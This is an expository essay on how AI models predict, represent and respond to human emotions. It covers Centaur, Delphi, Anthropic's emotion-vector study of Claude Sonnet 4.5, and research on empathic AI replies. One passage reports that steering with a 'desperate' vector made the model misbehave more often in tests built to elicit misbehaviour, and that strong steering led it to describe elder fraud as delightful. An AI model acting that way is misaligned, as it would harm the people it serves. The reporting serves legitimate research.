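Binz and colleagues report a similar check. On two experiments, Centaur's predictions were better than the estimated noise ceiling, which is possible because the estimate does not account for patterns across a person's successive choices. When they had Centaur predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half the ceiling. This result supports the critics on where Centaur's advantage comes from, and it also suggests that Centaur has learned something about the tasks, at least in these two experiments.

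A model with billions of weights can fit people's choices without anyone being able to say what process produced them, in the model or in the people. This objection would apply to Centaur even if it never used a shortcut. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource but disputes that Centaur contributes much to theories of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether a model that reproduces people's behaviour also shares the mechanisms behind it.

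Binz and colleagues say the next step is a unified theory, and give an example of how Centaur could help develop one. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcripts and proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule failed to predict some choices in which people followed a better expert against the majority, but Centaur predicted them correctly. The researchers used these cases to see where the rule failed, and combined its two parts into a weighted average. The new rule predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and it is an explanation that a person can read and test.

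The same method might help researchers study fear. They could write a simple rule for the shock experiment, such as "raise the estimate after a shock and otherwise leave it alone", and look at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. They would still need another measure, such as sweating, to find out whether those choices were related to fear.

### Verdicts without the revulsion

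Delphi learned from moral judgements instead of choices in games. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the first version. A user types in an act, such as "ignoring a phone call from my boss", and receives a short verdict, such as "It's bad". The training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgements from existing collections. Paid crowdworkers, mostly educated, white and American, had supplied these judgements.

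Suppose several crowdworkers read about a host who serves soup in a brand-new bedpan, feel slightly sick and answer "It's disgusting". Training makes Delphi more likely to give that answer for the same description and for similar ones, so it may say the same about a new chamber pot that no crowdworker ever considered. The crowdworkers' revulsion determined the answer, but Delphi needs only the link between a kind of act and a kind of verdict, much as the vision networks needed only a readout fitted to people's ratings. Delphi's published answers include "It is disgusting" and "It is gross".

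The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, matched 79.5%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a current model would need special training on moral judgements.

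Delphi also adjusts its verdicts to many changes of context. Its verdict is "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added details like these. When a detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's always shifted in the same direction, but by the same amount only 74.5% of the time.

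Delphi's mistakes are often strange. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it judged "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors to the website soon got it to give racist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site had a disclaimer.

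Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of wording by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. When a sentence stated that a group has a right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi disagreed 1.3% of the time overall, and 6.1% of the time for groups defined by wealth or class. When the sentence stated that the group *should* have the right, Delphi disagreed only 0.2% of the time overall. The researchers suggest that Delphi had learned to distinguish how the world is from how people think it ought to be. This is plausible because poor people often can't exercise such rights. But someone who wanted a moral verdict could easily use the first wording without realising that it mattered.

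Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka was "it is normal", but many people there consider it unclean and offensive. The crowdworkers had little reason to find it revolting. An American who relied on her own disgust would make the same mistake for the same reason, so the error comes more from the data than from Delphi's lack of feelings.

Delphi's data also mix several kinds of disapproval. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's verdicts include "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second reflects a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who think there is no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. Even if those psychologists are right, people can find something revolting without thinking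 it wrong, and a system that treats every negative verdict alike may miss the difference.

### Predicting, explaining and endorsing

Jonathan Haidt has studied how people judge acts that are disgusting but apparently harmless. In a 1993 study with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, he told people in Brazil and the United States about a family whose dog was killed by a car outside their house. The family had heard that dog meat was delicious, so they cooked the dog and ate it for dinner, and nobody saw them.

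To predict how people will judge an act, a model needs records of how they have judged similar acts and information about which group they belong to. Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts in Haidt's stories as matters of convention or personal preference, while most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought they were morally wrong. A model trained mainly on educated Americans could therefore predict one group well and the other badly. With the right data, it would not need to feel anything about the acts to predict either group's judgements.

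Explaining the condemnation is harder, partly because people who condemn the act can't reliably say why they do. In later interviews, Haidt and two colleagues challenged students' reasons for condemning harmless acts, such as eating a piece of a corpse that was due for cremation. When students mentioned a risk of disease, the interviewer reminded them that the meat was thoroughly cooked. Students often dropped their reason but still condemned the act, and some admitted that they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that people judge from a quick feeling and find reasons afterwards.

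A model that had learned from people's stated reasons would probably attribute their objection to the risk of the family falling ill. People do give that reason, but if Haidt is right, it is not why they object. To give a better explanation, the model would need a theory of disgust and evidence such as Haidt's interviews, both of which are available in text. It might then explain the verdict better than the people who gave it. But Haidt's interpretation is disputed, and Edward Royzman and his colleagues found that many people do not believe the assurance that nobody was harmed. Those people's reasons may be sincere, in which case a model that attributed their objections entirely to disgust would be wrong.

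Endorsing the condemnation means accepting that the family did something wrong, and correct predictions of people's judgements cannot establish that. Some philosophers would dismiss a verdict that rests only on revulsion, while others, such as Leon Kass, think revulsion can express wisdom that people cannot put into words. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to settle such questions. They describe Delphi as a predictor of judgements and say they do not necessarily endorse the ones it learned from. However, Delphi's answer, "It's wrong", reads as an endorsement, and "Most of the people we asked would call this wrong" would be more accurate.

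The difference matters more when other software acts on the verdicts. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a story-writing program by picking the sentences that Delphi rated most favourably. Such a program would tend to avoid sentences in which the family eats the dog, although nobody had decided that eating it was wrong. The stakes are higher when the revulsion is directed at people. As Jiang and colleagues note, hatred of minority groups often takes the form of moral disgust, and a system that predicts this disgust accurately can end up passing it on.

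They propose checking predicted verdicts against explicit principles, an approach they take from the philosopher John Rawls. An experimental version of Delphi combines its verdicts with ten general moral rules, including one against killing, and selects the answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. A rule against killing does not forbid the family from eating their dog, because a car killed it. Someone would have to decide whether to drop the verdict that eating the dog is wrong or add a principle that supports it, perhaps that people owe some respect to a dead pet.

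A user who had eaten her dog might ask an assistant whether to tell the neighbours, and a prediction that they would be horrified is what she needs to decide. If she asks whether she did something terrible, the same prediction does not answer her question, and presenting it as the answer could hurt her for no good reason.

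## Emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Centaur and Delphi can predict choices and verdicts well without anyone knowing how they do it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic searched the internal activity of one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for patterns that correspond to emotions such as fear. They also tested whether changing those patterns changes what the model does.

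### Finding a direction for fear

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers wanted to know which way the point moves when the text involves fear. They call this direction an emotion vector.

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "terrified" and "disgusted", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each one. Each story had to show a character feeling the emotion without using the word or its direct synonyms. In one "afraid" story, a man has been complaining about his partner to his mother in Russian, and he drops his coffee cup when he learns that his partner has been studying the language.

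The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. A plain average would mostly reflect what all the stories have in common, so they subtracted the average across all the emotions:

"afraid" vector = average activity in "afraid" stories − average activity across all emotions

The result could still include differences that have nothing to do with emotion. The "afraid" stories might happen to contain more dialogue, for example. To remove such differences, the researchers had Claude write dialogues with no emotional content and found the main directions in which its activity varied from one to another. They used enough directions to account for half of the variation, and removed them from every emotion vector. If v is an emotion vector and u is a neutral direction of length 1, the corrected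 vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

For example, if v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then v · u is 3 and v′ is (0, 4), which has no component along u. The main results also held without this correction. The researchers think some unrelated differences probably remain.

Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors reflect what Claude associates with fear, which may differ from what frightened people would report. The vectors could contain the same kind of mistakes an outside observer makes, which Tak and Gratch found in GPT-4.

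### What makes the fear vectors respond

The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's activity at any token aligned with each emotion's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Across a large collection of documents, similarity to each vector was highest in passages about the matching emotion. It also rose for messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose phone was almost dead while someone was trying to break into the apartment.

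Words like "break into" might be enough to produce that response, so the researchers also wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, has no pain left and wants help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which can kill. The model's early layers showed no clear difference in emotion at the digit that differed, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The difference peaked just before the model's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a similar test in which "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose increased.

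The user in this example is not afraid. The "terrified" vector seems to reflect a danger that the user has not noticed but that would worry a well-informed friend. This is useful for an assistant, but it means that the vector alone doesn't show what a user feels. It may activate because someone expresses fear, because someone ought to be afraid, or because the model is about to write something alarmed.

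Activity in the later layers also reflects grammar. When a user wrote that they were *not* feeling an emotion, the early layers still responded to the emotion word, but the response had almost disappeared by the late layers. The model evidently also kept track of which person felt which emotion. In 16 other texts, two people felt different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the representation of the other person's emotion stayed low.

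The study provides much less evidence about disgust. "Disgusted" was one of the 171 words, but not one of the dozen emotions the researchers used in most of their examples. When they sorted the vectors into ten clusters, the one for "disgusted" was grouped with "afraid" and 39 others, including "amazed" and "embarrassed". A cluster that broad is little evidence that the model represents disgust well, though it doesn't mean the model confuses disgust with fear.

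The "disgusted" vector could help explain why language models so often missed disgust in CAREBench. If it activated strongly on stories whose narrators had felt disgust, the model would be representing the disgust but leaving it out of its answer. If it hardly activated, the model would be missing the disgust altogether, much as Gemma hardly represented malice in Wu and Shi's experiment.

### Valence, arousal and simpler word models

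Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which the 171 emotion vectors differ most. The first accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 words that people had also rated, positions along the first direction correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second with arousal ratings at 0.66.

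Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this very surprising. They expect that a much simpler model might show a similar structure, even one that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. "Terrified" and "panicked" appear in similar sentences, so such a model would place them close together without understanding what frightens people.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found that this suspicion was largely right. The study used an open model without the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and the correlation with human valence ratings was 0.72. Much of the structure was already present in the fixed numbers that the model assigns to each token before the first layer processes it. But arousal correlated with people's ratings only in the late layers and only when all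 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

The valence result also extends beyond Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

A tidy arrangement of emotion words is therefore weak evidence that a model understands emotions. The Tylenol test is stronger evidence, because a fixed list of numbers representing the digit 8 would be the same whether the digit appeared in a dangerous dose or a bus timetable. To respond differently to the test's two messages, the model has to combine the number with information about the drug.

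### Whose nervousness is it?

In one of the study's test messages, a user writes that "the whole idea of AI systems like you makes me really nervous" and asks what Claude thinks. The model has to recognise that the user is nervous without making its own reply nervous.

The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the end of this message and seven others, and again just before each reply. The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). The "loving" vector rose before every reply, whatever the user had expressed. The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content better than those from the user's message (0.87 against 0.59). Claude's answer to the nervous user began, "I think that's a pretty reasonable reaction."

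These readings show that the vectors mostly follow whoever is speaking. They do not show whether the model still represents the user's nervousness while it is writing the reply. To find out, the researchers had Claude write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random, so that an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The four combinations turned out to use only two sets of directions:

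| Whose turn it is | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Human's | Present-speaker directions | Other-speaker directions |
| Assistant's | Other-speaker directions | Present-speaker directions |

The vectors for a nervous human during the human's turn and a nervous assistant during the assistant's turn were very similar. The vectors for a nervous speaker and a nervous listener were nearly unrelated. However, the vectors for speakers' emotions and those for listeners' emotions were arranged in much the same way, so emotions that were close together in one set were also close in the other.

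The two sets work rather like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is talking. While the nervous user is writing, the model should represent the nervousness along a present-speaker direction. Once Claude starts to reply, the user becomes the other speaker, so the nervousness should move to an other-speaker direction. The present-speaker directions are then free to represent a calm or caring reply. (The researchers measured this particular message only with the vectors from the stories, which resemble the present-speaker ones. The second half of this account is therefore an inference from the dialogues.)

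Neither set is specific to the human or the assistant. The researchers found much the same directions when they replaced the "human" and "assistant" labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no direction that represented only the Assistant's emotions, although they can't rule one out.

### Reacting to someone else's fear

The other-speaker vectors also seem to partly encode a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. The researchers tested this with steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it processes text. They gave the model only the greeting "Hi, Claude." When they added the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the reply included "Please, I need help." When they added the other-speaker vector for "afraid" instead, the model wrote "You're safe", and the other-speaker vector for "nervous" produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

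The researchers then compared the two sets of directions. For a frightened other speaker, the closest present-speaker emotion was "valiant", followed by "paranoid", "vigilant" and "defiant". "Afraid" was also among the six closest, so the model may represent some contagion of fear along with a protective response. For a nervous other speaker, however, the closest emotions were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", which would probably not calm that speaker.

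These similarities are weak, at most about 0.36. They may partly reflect how Claude usually writes conversations, because it wrote the dialogues. Some of the steered replies were also nonsense. For example, with the other-speaker vector for "surprised", the model introduced itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership.

The model keeps the two speakers' emotions partly separate, as Quesque and colleagues' definition of empathy requires, but these experiments do not show that it experiences any of these emotions. It uses much the same directions to process a nervous message as to write one, which is a little like the reuse that simulation theorists look for.

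*The Pain Axis* (2026) found more overlap between self and other. It extracted a single pain direction from each of 25 language models, and that direction responded to pain described in both the first and the third person, but more strongly to the speaker's own pain. The two results need not conflict, because the pain study looked for one direction that covers everyone's pain, while Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a separate direction for each speaker.

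### Changing what the model prefers

To test whether the vectors affect Claude's choices and not only how it writes about emotions, the researchers described 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for every possible pair in both orders. They used its 4,032 choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the way chess players are rated from their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

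Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). This could simply mean that the model associates pleasant words with acceptable tasks. The researchers therefore steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, this means the model would choose a steered activity over an unsteered one that had been ranked equally about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

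The researchers tested 35 vectors, and those that correlated more strongly with the model's preferences also changed those preferences more when added (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model chooses. But the researchers added them at half the usual size of the model's internal activity, and steering that strong can change how the model interprets an activity it is offered. When they asked it to describe helping someone defraud elderly people, adding the "blissful" vector at a lower strength produced "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the main experiment, the reply no longer mentioned fraud and was about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in preferences may therefore come from the model misinterpreting the activities.

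Steering with the "desperate" vector also made the model misbehave more often in tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, while steering with the "calm" vector made it misbehave less often.

### What "functional emotion" means

Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions. A functional emotion is a pattern of expression and behaviour that is modelled on that of a person under the influence of an emotion, and is produced partly by an internal representation of the emotion concept. A chatbot with a rule to answer every complaint with "I'm so sorry" would not meet this definition, because no representation of sorrow would produce the reply. Nor would a model that represented sorrow but never acted differently as a result.

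The definition does not require the model to feel anything, and the researchers did not try to find out whether it does. They expect a model trained on human text to have similar representations of hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort, and they do not claim that emotions are special. They chose emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or concern but seldom claim to be hungry.

Anthropic traces functional emotions to the way developers train language models. A model can better predict what an angry customer will write next if it represents the anger. Developers then train the model to play the character of an assistant, but they can't specify how it should behave in every situation. In situations they haven't covered, the model may draw on what it learned about people. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

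The emotion vectors responded to prompts in broadly similar ways before and after the model was trained as an assistant, which supports this explanation. Most of these representations seem to come from predicting human text. The assistant training made states such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

### No lasting mood

The emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion that matters for the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a terrified character, the fear vectors track the character's fear, and their activity may fall again when the story ends. In contrast, someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

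The researchers also searched for a longer-lasting state. They trained a readout to identify a character's emotion from 15 possibilities, using dialogues and stories in which the emotion was sometimes obvious and sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. The readout was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and the passages it picked out had little to do with emotion. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

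In the dialogues where a speaker concealed an emotion, the researchers also found what they call *emotion deflection* vectors. These activate when the situation implies an emotion that the speaker does not express, as when someone says "I am not angry" after an obvious insult. In one test, a man named David owes $30,000 to someone who has threatened to kill him. The unsteered model had David admit that he was afraid. When steered with the deflection vector for fear, it wrote, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." The vector represents the denial of fear more than an underlying fear, but it could still help a model recognise people who hide what they feel.

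The researchers found no lasting emotional state, but they looked only for simple directions in the model's activity, so one could still exist. A language model may also not need one, because it can use earlier tokens each time it writes a new one and so could recover the right emotion from the conversation when needed. An observer might then see a consistently sympathetic assistant even though nothing like a mood had lasted from one sentence to the next.

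### Fear and disgust induced by a prompt

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, but Magdalena Wekenborg and her colleagues at Dresden University of Technology used only words in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in June 2026. According to the team's own account, EKFZ for Digital Health's *Advancing research on the human mind*, they gave six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, standard texts meant to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress.

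The researchers then asked the models to rate their own feelings, as they would a human volunteer. Wekenborg told Nautilus (*Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?*, 2026) that the changes were specific to the emotion in the prompt, so that a model that had read the sadness prompt rated itself as sad but not as disgusted or angry. Larger models generally responded more than smaller ones.

Next, the models received the same instructions psychologists give people for a breathing or other mindfulness exercise, and their ratings of negative feelings fell. According to the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, a neutral text reduced these ratings much less, so the change was not just due to time passing. But even after the exercise, disgust, sadness and anger all stayed above their starting levels. Ben-Zion, Witte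 and colleagues had found the same with GPT-4 in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. Its reported anxiety rose after traumatic stories and only partly subsided after mindfulness exercises.

The induced states also affected later answers. After the sadness prompt, a model completed unfinished sentences more negatively, as people with depression often do, and the mindfulness exercise removed this bias. This is more interesting than the self-ratings because the task did not ask about feelings. Aceituno Cea notes that the researchers measured it in only one model, and they ran each condition just five times. The result concerns sadness, so it does not show that inducing fear or disgust would change a model's later answers as those emotions change people's.

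Self-ratings are hard to interpret in a language model. A person who rates her disgust at eight out of ten is reporting something she can notice, but a model that has just read a revolting story may give the same rating because that is how such a questionnaire would usually continue. Wekenborg accepts that the models may have recognised the experiment and given the answers it called for. The breathing exercise makes this more plausible. In people it works partly through the body, but a model has no body, so the text must have worked in some other way, perhaps because written accounts of breathing exercises usually end with someone feeling calmer.

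The Anthropic study also suggests caution about self-reports. When the researchers added emotion vectors and had the model complete "He feels", it readily described a man with the corresponding emotion. When it completed "I feel", the emotion was less clear, and the model often expressed doubt about whether it had feelings. With the "afraid" vector, it wrote that it was trying to answer a question it couldn't fully grasp. A model's self-reports may therefore depend heavily on how its developers taught it to talk about itself.

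### Does the model only describe emotions?

One interpretation of these findings is that language models only describe emotions. On this view, they have learned which words go with fear and what frightened people do, and they produce suitable text when prompted. This accounts well for the arrangement of the emotion words, which exists even before a model's first layer, and for the self-ratings in Dresden. It also explains why the same vectors represent emotions in Claude, its users and characters in stories, since a system that only describes emotions wouldn't need to represent its own differently from anyone else's.

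The view that the vectors are only for describing emotions has more trouble explaining the preference experiment. If it were right, adding the "hostile" vector should make Claude write about hostility without changing which tasks it chooses. A defender can reply that Claude may decide what "the Assistant" would do the way a novelist decides what a character would do. If she decides that her hero is desperate, he will make desperate choices, even though she is comfortable herself.

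Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this comparison, but they say the emotions still matter. Unlike a character in a novel, the assistant character answers real questions and carries out real tasks, so if a representation of desperation changes the character's behavior, it also changes what the system does.

The second reading is that learning to predict people gave the model something that works partly as their emotions do. The evidence supports only this partial similarity. The "terrified" vector responds to a dangerous dose even when the user is cheerful, and other emotion vectors change the model's choices. But human fear also speeds up the heart, outlasts the sentence that caused it and belongs to a particular person, whom it often protects, and nobody has found these features in Claude.

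An experiment could help decide between the two readings of the Dresden results. Researchers could repeat the fear prompt in an open model and measure the activation of its "afraid" vector while it works on an unrelated task. If the self-ratings rose but the activation stayed low, the model would probably be following the questionnaire's script. If the activation stayed high, the model became more cautious, and removing the vector eliminated the extra caution, the prompt would have induced a functional emotion.

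S.M.'s knowledge of fear has little effect on what she does. In Claude, the representation of an emotion can influence the model's choices, although nothing shows that it feels anything. If having an emotion requires only this kind of influence, Claude is not simply an agent without emotions, and its successes are weaker evidence that an agent can understand emotions without having them. But if it requires feeling, Claude may still be an agent without emotions that has learned from text alone to represent other people's fear separately from its own reply.

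## Replies to frightened and distressed people

A language model can often name the fear in someone's account of a real event more accurately than a typical stranger can. But correctly identifying the fear does not determine how the model should reply to a frightened person who writes to it.

Suppose a passenger on a long flight tells an AI assistant that her plane keeps dropping, she can't stop shaking and she is sure the plane will crash. The assistant correctly infers that she is terrified and predicts that the next drop will make her fear worse. It could still reply in very different ways.

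An AI assistant could tell a passenger who fears her plane will crash, "That sounds awful. I'd be terrified too." This might be some comfort coming from the man in the next seat, because he is on the same plane and she would know she is not alone. But the assistant is in no danger and has no good grounds for saying it. The reply also suggests that she is right to expect a crash.

The assistant could cite only accident rates: "Fatal accidents happen on fewer than one in a million commercial flights." She may already know this, just as the people who refused Rozin's juice knew that the cockroach was sterile. The reply also leaves out why the plane is dropping, and she may feel that the assistant hasn't noticed her fear.

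Or it could acknowledge the fear and then inform her: "Those drops are frightening, especially when you can't see what causes them. The plane is passing through uneven air, and engineers design planes for much rougher air than this. The bumps can hurt people who aren't strapped in, so it's best to keep your seat belt fastened." In appraisal theory's terms, the explanation reduces her uncertainty, and the seat belt gives her control over the risk of injury.

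Appraisal theory therefore gives a reason to expect the third reply to work best, though that is not evidence that it does. The best reply depends on more than her feelings. If she had written that the cabin was filling with smoke, she might be just as afraid, but the assistant should tell her to follow the crew's instructions. And if this were the fifteenth time that day she had asked whether she was safe, another explanation might do more harm than good.

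### What onlookers prefer

Most experiments on AI replies measure how compassionate they seem. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four of them. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five online participants chosen from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. In the other two, they came from five trained volunteers at a crisis line in Toronto.

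The 556 people who judged the replies saw each account with one human reply and one AI reply. They rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5 and chose the better reply. Only some of them knew which reply came from the AI system.

| Human writers | Judges | AI replies | Human replies | AI's lead, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected online participants | 54 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.58 | – |
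| Selected online participants | 197 | 4.06 | 3.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | 3.91 | 3.41 | – | 0.50 |

Judges rated GPT-4's replies higher in every experiment. In the two experiments that tested the effect of knowing who wrote the replies, that knowledge cut GPT-4's lead by more than half but did not remove it. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. In the last experiment, the judges also found GPT-4's replies more understanding, more validating and, by the widest margin, more caring.

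The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds because only five crisis volunteers wrote replies, and they are trained to talk to callers by telephone, where they can ask questions and hear how the person sounds. The judges found their replies no more compassionate than those of the selected online participants. The judges were also onlookers, and nobody in the experiment needed comforting. Observers in CAREBench often misjudged what a narrator had felt, and they might also misjudge what would have helped.

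GPT-4's success may owe much to a reliable formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathic language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what a person has said and validating their feelings. They conclude that language models consistently use a template built from such tactics, and that people like it. (Claude's "loving" vector also rose before every reply in Anthropic's test.) *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares the AI advantage to the wisdom of the crowd, in which the average of many people's guesses is often better than a typical single guess. Similarly, a model that has learned from millions of people's condolences may beat five individual writers without understanding the distressed person better than they do.

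### What the AI label changes

People who need comfort themselves also tend to rate AI replies highly, but less so when they know the replies come from AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in which participants wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI system. The AI replies made them feel more heard and better understood than the human replies did. But participants gave lower ratings to replies labelled as AI, whoever had written them. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects cancelled out, so correctly labelled replies from people and from AI made participants feel about equally heard.

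Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of believing that a person wrote a reply in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, explains that the 725 participants in the first study described a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute while another participant or an AI system supposedly wrote a reply. Those who believed that a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, so a random participant from this group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 60% of the time. Zhao repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, and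 found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations.

Even partial AI involvement can lower the ratings. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated the same advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when it was labelled as coming from an AI system than when it was labelled as coming from a human doctor. A label crediting both a human and an AI system lowered the ratings almost as much. Rubin and colleagues' participants also gave lower ratings to supposedly human replies if they suspected the writer had used AI, although Zhao's smaller study did not clearly confirm this.

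Labelling a reply as human or AI matters more for some kinds of reply than for others. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin and colleagues had the model emphasise understanding the person, sharing the feeling or caring about the person's welfare. The label made almost no difference to how empathic replies seemed when they emphasised understanding, but replies that emphasised sharing or caring seemed more empathic when participants thought a human had written them. This makes sense, because "you're frightened because you can't see what causes the drops" can be accurate whoever writes it, whereas "I'm so worried about you" loses its point if nobody is worried. An assistant that is open about being an AI may therefore do better to show the passenger that it understands her fear than to claim to share it.

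Many people also prefer a human when they have the choice. In four studies, Wenger and colleagues let 691 people choose repeatedly between a human reply and an AI reply, both accurately labelled. On average, participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they received as more empathic and said these replies made them feel more heard.

The size of that advantage depended on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, the AI replies scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. When Wenger and colleagues used the better human replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments, the difference fell to about 0.2 points.

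In the fourth study, participants each described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate empathy, chose a human or an AI system to reply to each, and later received up to two replies from the sources they had chosen. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.26 points higher than those of the human writers, who were strangers recruited online, on both empathy and feeling heard. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o answered only situations for which participants had wanted an AI reply, and they may have chosen humans for the ones that were hardest to answer well.

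*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and his colleagues, finds the same pattern in the wider literature. People rate AI's words higher, but they rate replies lower when these are labelled as AI, and they still prefer human empathy. In Rubin's studies, many people were willing to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once. Some even chose to wait for a human who would only read what they had written and not reply, so the quality of the wording can't explain their choice.

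### Models that perceive well and reply badly

Recognising a feeling and replying well to it are largely separate skills in language models. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in both English and Chinese. The models had to identify an emotion in some items, reason about one in others (for example, by predicting what someone would feel or judging how serious a crisis was), and reply to a person in an emotional conversation in the rest. The researchers scored the first two kinds for accuracy and compared the replies in pairs to give each model an Elo score.

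GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, ranked sixth for accuracy in English but first for its replies. In direct comparisons between the two in English, GPT-5 won 1.4% of those that did not end in a draw. Across all nine models, the published scores for accuracy and for replies correlate at about −0.1 in English and −0.2 in Chinese. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

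In one item, a woman prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, another Chinese model, stated the hurt that she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings and then set out communication techniques and a list of options. Lv and colleagues call this "solution-output mode", and it resembles the reply that gives the frightened passenger only accident rates. They also found that replies full of stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" scored lower, which suggests that the popular template can lose its effect when overused.

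A reply that people find stiff may still be useful. In English, GPT-5 ranked last for how natural its replies sounded and how well they matched the user's emotion, but second for helping the user regulate that emotion, a difference that a single ranking for "empathy" would hide.

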